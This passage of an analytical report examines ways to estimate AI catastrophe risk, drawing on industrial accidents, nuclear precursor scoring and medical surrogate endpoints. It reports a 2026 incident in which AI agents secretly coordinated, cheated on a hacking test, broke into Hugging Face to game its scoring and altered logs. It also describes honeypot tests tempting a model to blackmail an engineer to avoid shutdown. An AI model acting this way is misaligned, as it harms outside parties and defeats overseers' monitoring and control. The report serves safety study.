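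Multiplying these gives 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harm rose by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure tripled, so the share of these conversations that went badly fell from 60 to 33 percent. The label is "mitigating", which came up in 58.6 percent of simulations, while 31.6 percent were unclassifiable and 9.8 percent were escalating.

The label "mitigating" sounds more reassuring than it should, since the second year had 1.6 million more harmful conversations than the first. The team warns that a question can have this label while total harm is large and growing.

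The result also depends heavily on one company's tests of its own product. OpenAI's share of chatbot use fell to about 60 percent over the period, and nobody has similar test figures for other chatbots. A rough calculation suggests that the direction of the result would probably hold anyway. If all chatbots started at 60 percent and only ChatGPT improved, the overall share would still have fallen to about 44 percent in 2025. The conclusion would be more doubtful if OpenAI's grading were wrong or its test conversations were unlike real ones.

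The simulation doesn't capture that kind of error. It also treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, although the team calculated both from the same number of users. If an error in that number changes both estimates by the same proportion, it cancels out of the harm rate. The 58.6 percent therefore isn't a precise probability.

The incident databases contributed very little. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of harms in those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, almost entirely because two of the 2025 entries described problems across whole platforms. For a harm this common and private, a random sample of conversations would be much more useful than news stories, but only the companies can easily take one.

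The method yields no conclusion about AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial firms. In data collected by the telecoms company Verizon, confirmed breaches at these firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose by 40 percent. However, Verizon's contributors change from year to year, and the size of most affected firms is unknown. Exposure would be the number of attempted attacks, which is also unknown because attackers don't report failed attempts. Anyone testing a hacking benchmark against cyber losses would face the same difficulty.

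The two research teams disagree about how much anyone can conclude about deepfakes. Mengesha and colleagues label deepfake scams unclassifiable. Abraham and colleagues classify deepfake incidents in general as "endemic and unmitigated" since March 2022. They measured exposure by the number of people who had bookmarked eight deepfake programs on the software site GitHub. Bookmarks reflect programmers' interests and are probably a poor measure of how many people make deepfakes with ordinary phone apps. The team's six-phase rules gave "endemic and mitigated", but the team chose the more pessimistic label because it knew of no intervention that had reduced the risk at a structural level. Leaving deepfakes unclassified seems better when the measure of exposure is this weak.

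### What mandatory reporting will reveal

Companies know about many incidents that never reach the news, but they have reasons not to report them. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, explains that a written record of harm can become evidence in a lawsuit against the company that wrote it. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, had hoped that companies would contribute to it, but eight years later few do.

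Laws can require AI developers and deployers to report incidents. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU AI Act requires providers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report theirs to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 applies to only a few frontier developers, who must report only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and losses of control over a model. A similar New York law takes effect in 2027.

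These laws should reveal some events that journalists would never hear about. For example, a model that escapes its developer's control inside a company's own network may leave no victim to alert the press. Many experts concerned about AI catastrophe worry about this kind of event, so even a few well-documented cases could change their estimates.

However, the public may not learn much from them. The EU's reports go to different authorities, and no rule requires anyone to combine or publish them. SB 53 does not require companies to publish their reports, although from 2027 a state agency must publish an annual summary of anonymous, aggregated information. The EU's definition of a serious incident also leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. Neither law would have produced the count of harmful chatbot conversations.

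Small numbers will make any trend hard to read. Suppose regulators receive three reports one year and six the next. Even if the underlying rate had not changed, the second year would get six or more of the nine reports about a quarter of the time. The first few years will be especially difficult, because reports may rise simply as companies learn what they have to report, as reported COVID-19 cases rose when more people could get tests.

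Stricter penalties won't necessarily produce better data. Wei and Heim studied nine safety-critical industries and found that few reporting systems both hold companies accountable and help everyone learn from mistakes, since people who fear a fine are less willing to volunteer information. Aviation deals with this by running separate systems, including at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. McGregor suggests that governments begin with security incidents, where sharing information is already normal and less likely to lead to lawsuits.

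More laws may follow. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define types of AI incident and set out a path to federal reporting. In November, after an OpenAI agent breached a health department website, Australia's prime minister announced a regulator that would require rapid incident reports, according to an entry in the OECD's monitor.

California's rules for self-driving cars remain a better model for measuring risk than SB 53 or the EU AI Act, because companies have to report their miles as well as their collisions. Neither law pairs incident reports with a public figure for usage. A regulator who sees reports double under either one will have to guess whether AI has become more dangerous or people are using it twice as much.

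## Reasoning from frequent small harms to rare catastrophes

If regulators could count both incidents and usage, they would know the true rate of small AI harms. That rate would help them estimate the risk of catastrophe only if small harms and catastrophes are connected, either because they share causes or because a catastrophe begins as a small harm that nobody stops. Safety engineers have argued about this connection since the 1930s, and they have many more accidents to study than AI researchers do.

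### The accident triangle

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich published the best-known ratio in workplace safety. According to the Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life*, he studied about 1,500 organisations and concluded that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that injure nobody. Diagrams usually show the ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many managers took the ratio to mean that they could prevent deaths by reducing minor accidents.

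Krause (2010), in *New Findings on Serious Injury and Fatality Prevention*, distinguishes the descriptive claim that serious injuries are rarer than minor ones from the predictive claim that reducing minor injuries will reduce serious ones in proportion. The descriptive claim is true of most kinds of accident, but the predictive claim doesn't follow from it.

For example, suppose a factory has 1,000 slips a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone, and ten gas leaks, each with a 1 in 100 chance. Each hazard causes an expected 0.1 deaths a year. If the factory halves its slips, its accident count falls by almost half, but its expected deaths fall by only a quarter. If the gas leaks then double, expected deaths end up higher than they were originally, although the accident count is still down by almost half.

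Manuele (2017) calls the predictive claim a myth that lacks sound evidence. Yorio and Moore (2018) note that the triangle has shaped public policy even though recent research challenges both the fixed ratio and the idea that minor and severe accidents have similar causes. An older study, *Fatal and non-fatal occupational accidents*, compared 20 fatal accidents with 79 serious non-fatal ones and found that the two groups differed in accident type and contributing factors. The sample is small, but the causes differed even though fatal and serious non-fatal accidents are neighbouring levels of the triangle.

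This evidence counts against a universal ratio, but minor accidents can still be useful indicators. For example, a factory where slips cause most of the deaths can learn a lot from counting slips.

### Low injury rates at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. A panel chaired by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, then reviewed safety at all five of BP's US refineries. The panel distinguished personal safety, which concerns accidents, such as falls, that usually hurt one worker, from process safety, which concerns leaks, fires and explosions (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). Process safety depends on factors such as equipment design, inspections and working alarms.

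BP had significantly improved its personal injury rates and took this as a sign that its process safety was acceptable too. The panel concluded that the injury data had given the company "a false sense of confidence". BP tracked some measures of process safety, but apparently did not understand or accept what they implied about the risk of a major accident. It also combined the refineries' figures before reporting them to senior managers, which could hide a problem at one site.

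Injury rates can improve while the risk of an explosion stays the same or rises, because the two depend on different precautions. Similarly, an AI developer could train its chatbot to give fewer harmful answers while the security around its internal agents got worse. The panel did not investigate the cause of the explosion, so its findings don't prove that better indicators would have prevented it, and one explosion doesn't show that low injury rates are a bad sign.

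Johnson reports in *A 'significant and disturbing trend'* that five years after the explosion, trade associations were still citing low injury rates as evidence that refineries had become safer, while government inspectors were finding many failures to identify and correct faulty equipment. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) later reviewed an industry standard with four tiers of process safety indicators, from actual releases to earlier warning signs. Only the first two tiers were standardised as rates, so companies still could not easily compare the earliest warning signs.

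### Extending the curve

Another approach is to measure how quickly events become rarer as they become more severe, and extend the curve to catastrophes. For some kinds of harm, a power law describes the larger events fairly well:

P(X > x) = (x/x0)^−α.

X is the number of deaths in an event that kills at least x0 people, and α sets how fast the probability falls as the death toll rises. If α is 1, events ten times as deadly are ten times as rare. If α is 1.5, they are about 32 times as rare.

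If x0 is ten deaths, a million deaths is 100,000 times x0. The probability that an event exceeds a million deaths is 1 in 100,000 if α is 1, and about 3 in 100 million if α is 1.5. The first probability is more than 300 times the second.

A modest amount of data isn't enough to tell which value of α is right. Suppose a database holds 50 AI incidents that each killed at least ten people. On average, five of them would exceed 100 deaths if α is 1, and 1.6 would if α is 1.5. If three do, both values fit about equally well, because the chance of exactly three is about 14 percent under each.

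Using the exact death toll of each event improves the estimate of α but still leaves it too imprecise. The standard error of α is roughly α/√n, where n is the number of events, so an estimate of 1.2 from 50 events has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.87 to 1.53. Across that interval, the chance that an event exceeds a million deaths ranges from about 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 46 million. Reporting bias adds to the error, because databases that miss more small events than large ones make the tail look heavier than it is.

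### A real extrapolation

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, applied this approach to 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. They estimated the probability that at least one would be as large as the 11 September 2001 attack on New York, which they counted as 2,749 deaths.

They removed that attack from the data, drew 10,000 random resamples of the rest, and fitted a power law to the attacks in each resample that killed at least ten people. Their power law has an α of 1.4 in the notation above. (The paper gives 2.4 because it uses the exponent of the probability density.) Under this power law, an attack that kills at least ten people has about a 1 in 2,600 chance of killing 2,749 or more. The data contain roughly 1,000 attacks that killed at least ten people, so the chance that at least one would kill 2,749 or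 more is about 30 percent.

Other curves fitted the data about as well but gave different answers:

| Curve | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, starting at ten deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, starting point also estimated | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

All four curves imply that the attack was not a freak event, which is a useful result. But the highest estimate is three times the lowest, even though the curves had to extend to only five or six times the death toll of the next-largest attack in the data, which killed about 500 people. At a million deaths, 2,000 times that toll, the gap between the curves would be much wider, because the last two eventually fall faster than any power law.

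The study also has some of the best evidence that counts of small harms can help estimate the number of larger ones. Deadly attacks rose about twentyfold between 1999 and 2006, mainly because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, but the share that killed at least ten people stayed at around 8 percent. The total alone would therefore have given a fairly good estimate of the number of severe attacks. For the same reason, Clauset and Woodard's forecast for 2012–2021 depended heavily on how many deadly attacks there would be each year. They put the chance of another attack as large as September 11 at 4 to 12 percent with 400 deadly attacks a year, and at 19 to 46 percent with 2,000.

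Clauset and Woodard's method treats attacks as independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, reports that other statisticians questioned both this assumption and the modelling of extreme events. Clauset and Woodard agree that the assumption would be "foolish" if taken strictly or over very long periods, but think it works reasonably well for global data over a few decades.

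Extrapolating from small harms to catastrophes is much less reasonable for AI. If 100 AI incidents a year each killed at least ten people, the power law would imply a million-death event about once in 1,000 years if α is 1, and about once in 300,000 years if α is 1.5. If a new mechanism, such as an AI that helps someone make a pathogen, added a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an event each year, it would double the first rate and multiply the second by more than 300. The record of past incidents would look the same with or without the new mechanism until it caused such an event.

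Extrapolation can also overstate the risk. Robotaxi crashes may follow a power law for small numbers of deaths, but no single crash can kill a million people. Any one mechanism has a limit on how much harm it can cause, and past events may not show what that limit is.

### Scoring each event by how close it came

Nuclear regulators also have very few catastrophes to study, but they have a better method than counting small problems. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) runs the Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which looks for events that completed some of the steps to a severe accident and estimates how likely each was to complete the rest. The NRC set up the programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). A review committee had recommended studying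 precursors the year before.

According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), analysts score an event that disrupts a reactor by calculating the probability that it would have damaged the reactor's core (the conditional probability of core damage). They treat the failures that happened as certain and give everything else its usual chance of failing. An event normally counts as a precursor if its score is at least 1 in a million, and as a "significant" precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress, if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

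In one scored event, on 10 August 2020, a windstorm with gusts of up to about 130 miles an hour hit the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa and damaged all six of its sources of outside power. The reactor shut down automatically, two diesel generators supplied electricity, and a steam-driven pump kept water in the reactor. Debris then clogged a strainer in the water system that cooled one of the generators, so operators bypassed the strainer. Outside power returned after about 25 hours, and the core was never damaged.

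The NRC's *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (2021) puts the chance of core damage at 8 in 10,000, with a range from 1 to 20 in 10,000. The analysts treated the loss of outside power, the clogged strainer, and the absence of a diesel fire pump (out for maintenance) as certain. They then added up the ways the remaining equipment and people could have failed. In the most likely route, which made up 35 percent of the total, both generators and both high-pressure pumping systems fail and nobody restores power within half an hour.

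The score depends on some uncertain assumptions. These are the effects of changing a few of them:

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| The generator with the bypassed strainer is twice as likely to stop running | +89% |
| Staff are five times as likely to make mistakes with portable backup equipment | +135% |
| The plant has no portable backup equipment | about ten times as high |

A preliminary analysis gave exactly 1 in 1,000, which would have made the event "significant". According to the NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho*, analysts lowered the score after the plant's owner and an industry group commented, partly by allowing for the chance that outside power would return within 24 hours. That seems fair, since a line to the plant was working again after about 23 hours, but it also shows how much a label can depend on one judgement. Most of these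 changes alter the score by a factor of two or three, whereas the uncertainty about α in the example of 50 AI incidents altered the answer by a factor of 2,000.

Scoring also shows why counting precursors can mislead. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024. Two of them, including the Duane Arnold storm, account for about 65 percent of the total risk. If the plants had prevented half of the other 72, the count would have fallen by almost half and the risk by less than a fifth.

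### Do the scores match what happened?

If the scores are right, their sum over many events should roughly equal the expected number of core-damage accidents. For 1973 to 1979, the scores of significant precursors on the NRC's list add up to about 0.96. One US power reactor suffered core damage in those years, at Three Mile Island. The list leaves out that accident because the damage actually happened. The scores since 1980 add up to about 0.06, and no US power reactor has had a core-damage accident in that time.

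This agreement is encouraging but weak. A 1975 fire at Browns Ferry and a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco make up nearly three-quarters of the earlier total. Analysts also scored these events after Three Mile Island, when they knew more about how accidents develop. A single accident is statistically compatible with any expected number of accidents from about 0.03 to 5.6. Even so, few methods for estimating the risk of a rare disaster can pass any test against outcomes.

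The method needs a lot of information. The NRC has a risk model for each plant that sets out how a fault could lead to core damage. It also has failure rates from decades of operation and estimates of how often people make mistakes. Plants must report certain events by law, and in 2024 the programme reviewed 165 such reports, studied 24 in more depth and identified ten precursors, including one that came from an inspection instead of a report. Core damage also has an agreed technical definition. A model can still omit a sequence that nobody has thought of, which would make the score too low.

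### The July 2026 break-in as a precursor

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, published in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages and helped each other cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the test's scoring worked so they could trick it.

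The agents' behavior looks like a precursor to losing control of AI. Many people who worry about that outcome describe a sequence in which systems escape their restrictions, cooperate without permission, hide what they are doing and attack outside targets. The agents did some of each, though mostly to get a better score.

The isolation between agents failed first, and the barrier between the test and the outside world also failed. Hugging Face's own defences did not keep the agents out, and OpenAI's monitoring did not prevent an attack that lasted several days. Some other protections seem to have held. The agents changed some accessible logs, but investigators did not see them alter the master record of their actions. Investigators could also read the agents' written reasoning, and found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The rarity of deception is reassuring,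 but it describes how these agents behaved and wouldn't protect anyone from agents with different aims.

Even this list is provisional. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards and the full extent of the security breach. According to their report, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI and focused mainly on 7 to 13 July. An NRC analyst would also need to know about the periods before and after those dates, because OpenAI has said that agents were already using unauthorised message boards in May and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July.

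A better investigation would still not produce an agreed conditional probability. Experts would first have to agree on the AI equivalent of core damage. It could be an AI that copies itself beyond anyone's control, an attack that kills many people, or extinction, and the same event would have a different probability of leading to each. They would also have to work out which steps remained between the break-in and that outcome. A sceptic could argue that the agents' only goal was to pass a test and that they would have stopped once they had passed, so the event was never on a path to catastrophe. Someone more worried could reply that the same abilities would be dangerous in agents with another goal.

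Suppose they did agree on a map in which three more safeguards would have had to fail. The score would be 1 in a million if each safeguard had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, but 1 in 8 if each had a 1 in 2 chance. No operating record shows which score is closer to the truth.

Multiplying the failure probabilities of AI safeguards can also understate the chance that they all fail, because they may not fail independently. The NRC has the same problem with equipment that shares a cause of failure, and in the Duane Arnold analysis it assumed that about 13 percent of strainer blockages would affect both cooling systems at once. For AI, the share could be far higher if the monitor is another copy of the model it monitors. The agents also searched for weaknesses and shared what they found, a source of failure that doesn't apply to strainers.

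Better records would help with some of this. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. It wants the companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. To calculate failure rates, analysts would also need to know how many times each safeguard worked when an agent ran into it. In the meantime, investigators could record which safeguards failed, held or went untested in each incident. That would at least distinguish incidents stopped by the last remaining safeguard from those that never came near the last few.

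### When an accident lowers the risk

A visible accident may prompt people to take precautions that make a worse one less likely. Suppose someone puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 4 percent. A serious accident convinces them that AI is more dangerous than they thought, which would double their estimate to 8 percent if nobody responded. If new safeguards remove a quarter of that risk, the estimate falls to 6 percent. If they remove three-quarters, it falls to 2 percent, which is half the original estimate, or a relative risk of 0.5. So the major AI accident that LEAP's median expert considers more likely than not by 2050 could either raise or lower the estimated risk of a catastrophe.

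Nuclear safety has a strong example of the protective effect. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, in which a tsunami cut off the plant's power, the NRC ordered US plants to prepare backup strategies that included portable equipment. Duane Arnold Energy Center had reported full compliance before the 2020 storm. Staff never had to use the equipment during the storm, but without it the chance of core damage would have been about 1 in 130 instead of 1 in 1,250. The estimate is fairly robust, since it would rise by only 57 percent even if the portable equipment failed ten times as often as permanent equipment.

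BP, by contrast, knew about earlier accidents that could have led it to reduce the risk, but it did not change enough in response. Its complex in Grangemouth, Scotland, had serious process accidents in 2000, and the Baker panel found that BP had not fully applied the lessons at its US refineries. Its Texas City refinery had two fatal incidents in 2004, the year before the explosion there.

One likely reason for the difference is that the NRC could order plants to act and check that they had, while BP's managers had a lot of discretion. Two cases from different industries can't establish this. Responses also tend to target the last accident. Portable generators, for example, help a lot when a plant loses power, but much less if the next accident begins some other way.

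A decade without a major accident may mean that the safeguards are good, but the Baker panel warns that it can also make people complacent, so that they stop maintaining equipment and "forget to be afraid". A few uneventful years in AI could therefore lower a forecaster's estimate of the danger while weakening the precautions that limit it.

Forecasters can deal with some of this by asking about the accident and the response separately. They could estimate the risk of catastrophe if a serious accident leads to tested new safeguards within a year, and again if it doesn't. The warning-shot question in the conditional trees study doesn't cover the authorities' response, which determines whether the risk goes up or down, so a "yes" alone wouldn't show which had happened.

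## Whether an indicator still works once people act on it

A company that gets a worrying test score will usually try to improve it, and a regulator may reward the company for succeeding. To judge the company's response, we need to know whether the changes that improved the score also reduced the danger. The test's predictive record can't establish this, even if it is good.

Medical researchers have a lot of experience with this problem. Deaths can take years to accumulate, so researchers often judge treatments by a surrogate, such as blood pressure or tumour size.

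### Drugs that improved the indicator and killed patients

After a heart attack, people whose hearts often produce extra, irregular beats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors had drugs that suppressed these beats, and it seemed reasonable to expect the drugs to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), researchers first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, and only these patients entered the main trial, where researchers randomly gave them either that drug or a placebo.

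Each drug had therefore already improved the indicator in every patient who received it. Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died (7.7 percent), compared with 22 of 725 on the matching placebos (3.0 percent). The researchers stopped this part of the trial. In the final count, summarised by Journal Watch, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

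A follow-up trial of a third drug, moricizine, also ended early. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports too many cardiac deaths in the first two weeks of treatment and little chance of finding a long-term benefit. Nonfatal problems, such as fainting, had been about as common with encainide or flecainide as with placebo, so tracking them too would probably not have revealed the danger.

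An invented example shows how an indicator can predict deaths correctly and still give the wrong answer about a drug. Each group has 1,000 patients:

| | Placebo: patients | Placebo: deaths | Drug: patients | Drug: deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many extra beats | 500 | 25 (5%) | 100 | 11 (11%) |
| Few extra beats | 500 | 5 (1%) | 900 | 63 (7%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 30 (3%) | 1,000 | 74 (7.4%) |

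In both groups, patients with many extra beats die more often than those with few. But the drug adds 6 percentage points to everyone's risk for reasons unrelated to the extra beats, and deaths more than double. Someone who knew only the placebo death rates would apply them to the drug group, expect 5 + 9 = 14 deaths, and wrongly conclude that the drug more than halves mortality.

### Prentice's criterion

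Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, defined the condition that a surrogate has to meet. Once we know a patient's surrogate reading, knowing which treatment they received should tell us nothing more about the outcome. With U for the outcome, S for the surrogate and Z for the treatment, this is

P(U | S, Z) = P(U | S).

The surrogate also has to predict the outcome, so P(U | S) can't equal P(U). Prentice wrote both conditions in terms of the rate at which the outcome occurs over time, given the surrogate's history, but the idea is the same. The invented drug example fails the first condition because patients with few extra beats have a 1 percent risk on placebo and a 7 percent risk on the drug.

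If the criterion holds, a treatment can't change the outcome without changing the surrogate. A treatment that changes the surrogate will normally change the outcome too, unless its effects on different patients exactly cancel out.

Prentice's example of breast cancer screening shows how hard it is to find such a surrogate. Researchers wanted to use diagnoses of "advanced" cancer in place of deaths. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out are rarely fatal, but narrow enough that screened and unscreened women diagnosed with advanced cancer have the same risk of dying. Broadening the definition makes the first requirement easier to meet and the second harder. Anyone defining a "serious" AI incident as a surrogate for catastrophe would have the same difficulty.

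Molenberghs (2002) notes that Prentice's criteria are not straightforward to verify. One reason is that they require a difference of exactly zero, and a small trial can miss a real difference. Statisticians have therefore tried to measure how much of a treatment's effect passes through the surrogate. Their "proportion explained" is 1 minus the ratio of the effect among patients with the same surrogate reading to the total effect. For the invented drug, this is 1 − 6/4.4, or −36 percent. A negative proportion has no literal meaning, but here it shows that the drug's harm did not come through the extra beats.

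Prentice also stresses that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood-pressure drugs, but it is unlikely to work for cholesterol drugs, which don't act through blood pressure. Similarly, a test of hacking ability might help a company compare two ways of removing dangerous knowledge from a model, but it would not help the company decide whether to check users' identities.

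Evidence that a treatment is harmful can also be applied too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, accepts the trial's result for heart attack survivors but argues that doctors wrongly extended it to patients with other heart conditions, whom the trial had not studied.

### Comparing effects across many trials

A single trial can't show whether a surrogate will work for the next treatment. The meta-analytic test uses many trials, each of which measured both the surrogate and the outcome. For trial i, write αᵢ for the treatment's effect on the surrogate and βᵢ for its effect on the outcome. Researchers then fit a line,

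βᵢ = a + bαᵢ + error,

and calculate R², the share of the variation in the outcome effects that the surrogate effects account for. If R² is close to 1, someone who knows only a new treatment's effect on the surrogate can predict its effect on the outcome fairly well.

Whether patients with worse readings do worse is a separate question from whether an indicator still works once people act on it. Molenberghs, Alonso Abad and colleagues, in *Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Studies*, measure a surrogate's validity separately for individuals and for trials, using five schizophrenia trials as an example. Extra heartbeats would score well on the individual measure and badly on the trial measure.

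The test needs many trials, because more patients per trial can't make up for having few trials to compare. With five trials, the correlation between the two sets of effects has to reach 0.88 to be statistically significant. The new treatment also has to resemble the old ones. Twenty trials of drugs that all lower blood pressure the same way provide little evidence about a drug that works differently.

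An AI company could run this test on smaller harms. For each of 30 changes to its models, it could record the effect on a safety test before release and the effect on confirmed misuse per million conversations afterwards. A high R² between the two effects would be good evidence that the safety test is useful for choosing between such changes. This would not establish anything about catastrophe, but it would be better evidence than most safety tests have now.

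### The surrogate index

One short-term measure rarely captures everything a treatment does. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang developed a way to combine several in *The surrogate index*. It takes three steps:

1. In an older set of data that includes the long-term outcome, fit a model that predicts this outcome from the short-term measures and people's background characteristics.
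2. In a newer experiment, use the model to calculate a predicted outcome for each person. This prediction is the surrogate index.
3. Subtract the control group's average index from the treated group's average.

For example, suppose in older data, people who had a job after a year worked for 60 percent of the next nine years, and people without one worked for 25 percent. A new programme raises the share of people with a job after a year from 40 to 50 percent. The average index is 39 percent for the control group and 42.5 percent for the treated group, so the estimated long-term effect is 3.5 percentage points. A real index would use several quarters of employment and earnings instead of job status at a single point.

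Athey and her co-authors tried the method on a job-training experiment in California whose long-run results were already known. They found that employment rates from the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years. The standard errors were 35 percent smaller than those of an estimate based on the full nine years of results. Researchers using the nine-year results would have needed more than twice as many participants to get the same precision.

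This is an impressive result, but the short-term and long-term measures were both employment, and the index may not work as well for other programmes. A scheme that pushed people into the first available job could raise early employment without doing much for their later careers.

The method depends on three assumptions. The experiment must assign the treatment randomly, or as good as randomly. The short-term measures must together meet Prentice's criterion. The relationship between those measures and the outcome must be the same in the older data as in the experiment, which *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016) calls comparability of the samples. The paper suggests that a rich set of measures may meet Prentice's criterion when a single one does not. But Kallus and Mao (2020) write in *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* that strong surrogate conditions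 "almost always fail in practice".

*When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) points out that any bias in the prediction model carries over to the estimate. The usual error bars can also be too narrow because they treat the model's weights as known. If researchers already know the long-term outcomes for some people in the experiment, they can correct the bias by comparing those outcomes with the model's predictions.

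For AI catastrophe, only the assumption about random assignment can partly hold. A company can run a proper experiment on test scores by training several copies of a model in different ways and comparing them. But it can't do this for catastrophe, because a catastrophe caused by one version would affect everyone, including people using the other versions.

The comparability assumption fails completely. With no past AI catastrophes to learn from, nobody can fit the prediction model or correct its bias.

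Prentice's criterion can't be tested for AI catastrophe either, and there are good reasons to doubt that it holds. Safety training might teach a model to recognise tests, and it might also make the model's developer more confident. Suppose training cuts a model's rate of dangerous actions from two to one per million tasks, and the developer responds by giving it five times as many unsupervised tasks. The expected number of dangerous actions then rises by a factor of 2.5, even though the test result is accurate.

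### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

Two arguments from economics explain why an indicator may stop working when people act on it. They are easy to confuse, but they describe different problems that need different remedies.

Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. The best-known version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." People who gain from a better score look for the easiest way to get one, which may not improve what the score is supposed to measure.

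Suppose a model's score on a safety test is the sum of two independent parts, how safely the model behaves in general and how familiar it is with that kind of test. Among models that nobody has prepared for the test, the standard deviation is 10 points for safe behaviour and 3 points for familiarity. Safe behaviour then accounts for 100/109, or 92 percent, of the variance in scores. If developers start preparing their models to different degrees, the standard deviation of familiarity might rise to 20 points while that of safe behaviour stays the same. Safe behaviour would then account for 100/500, or 20 percent, of the variance, making the score a poor guide to how safely a model behaves.

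The Lucas critique applies even if nobody tries to influence the measure. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships in economic models reflect how people behaved under past policies, and that people change their behaviour when policy changes. In the past, for instance, unemployment was often lower when inflation was high, partly because inflation took people by surprise. A government that deliberately kept inflation high to create jobs would create fewer than the past pattern suggested, because companies and workers would come to expect the inflation and set prices and wages accordingly.

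An AI company could make the same mistake. Suppose its chatbot refuses to write malware, and only one conversation in 100,000 includes a request for it. The chatbot has a billion conversations a year, so it gets 10,000 such requests. The company decides that so few requests can't do much harm and removes the refusals to avoid annoying programmers. The count was accurate and nobody had manipulated it, but requests were rare because people expected a refusal. When they hear that the chatbot now helps, requests rise to one in 5,000 conversations, or 200,000 a year.

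Keeping a test secret helps against Goodhart's law, because developers can't easily prepare for tasks they haven't seen. Secrecy would not have helped the company with the malware requests. To avoid that mistake, the company would have had to think about how users would respond, or try the change on a small group first. But a small trial might miss the effect if news of the change takes time to spread.

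### Training a model on its test

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic researchers compared a test score with a broader measure after several kinds of training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used "honeypot" tests, which are fictional situations that tempt a model to misbehave. For example, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The team trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often each took the bait. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

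| Training data | Amount | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which an AI behaves well | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

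The models in the last two rows did equally well on the test, but the one trained on advice did better on a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on such audits. In the advice data, the person has the dilemma and the AI only comments on it, so the model could not simply have learned how to respond to that type of test.

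Prentice's criterion rules out this kind of failure. Two treatments led to the same surrogate reading but different results on the broader measure. Anyone using the test score has to know how the developer achieved it.

Kutasov and colleagues consider training on test-like cases risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect. Suppose one model in five has a serious problem, and 20 percent of the flawed models and 90 percent of the sound ones pass a test. A model that passes then has about a 5 percent chance of having the problem. If developers train directly for the test, so that 95 percent of the flawed models and 99 percent of the sound ones pass, that chance rises to about 19 percent, close to the 20 percent chance before testing.

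The better audit result is encouraging, but an audit is itself an indicator. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can't rule out that even Claude Opus 4.5, a later and much better-behaved model, would take catastrophic action in some situations. Their experiments show that some training carries over from one set of artificial situations to a quite different set, but it is still unknown whether it carries over to a situation in which a model could do enormous damage.

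### Removing hacking knowledge from a model

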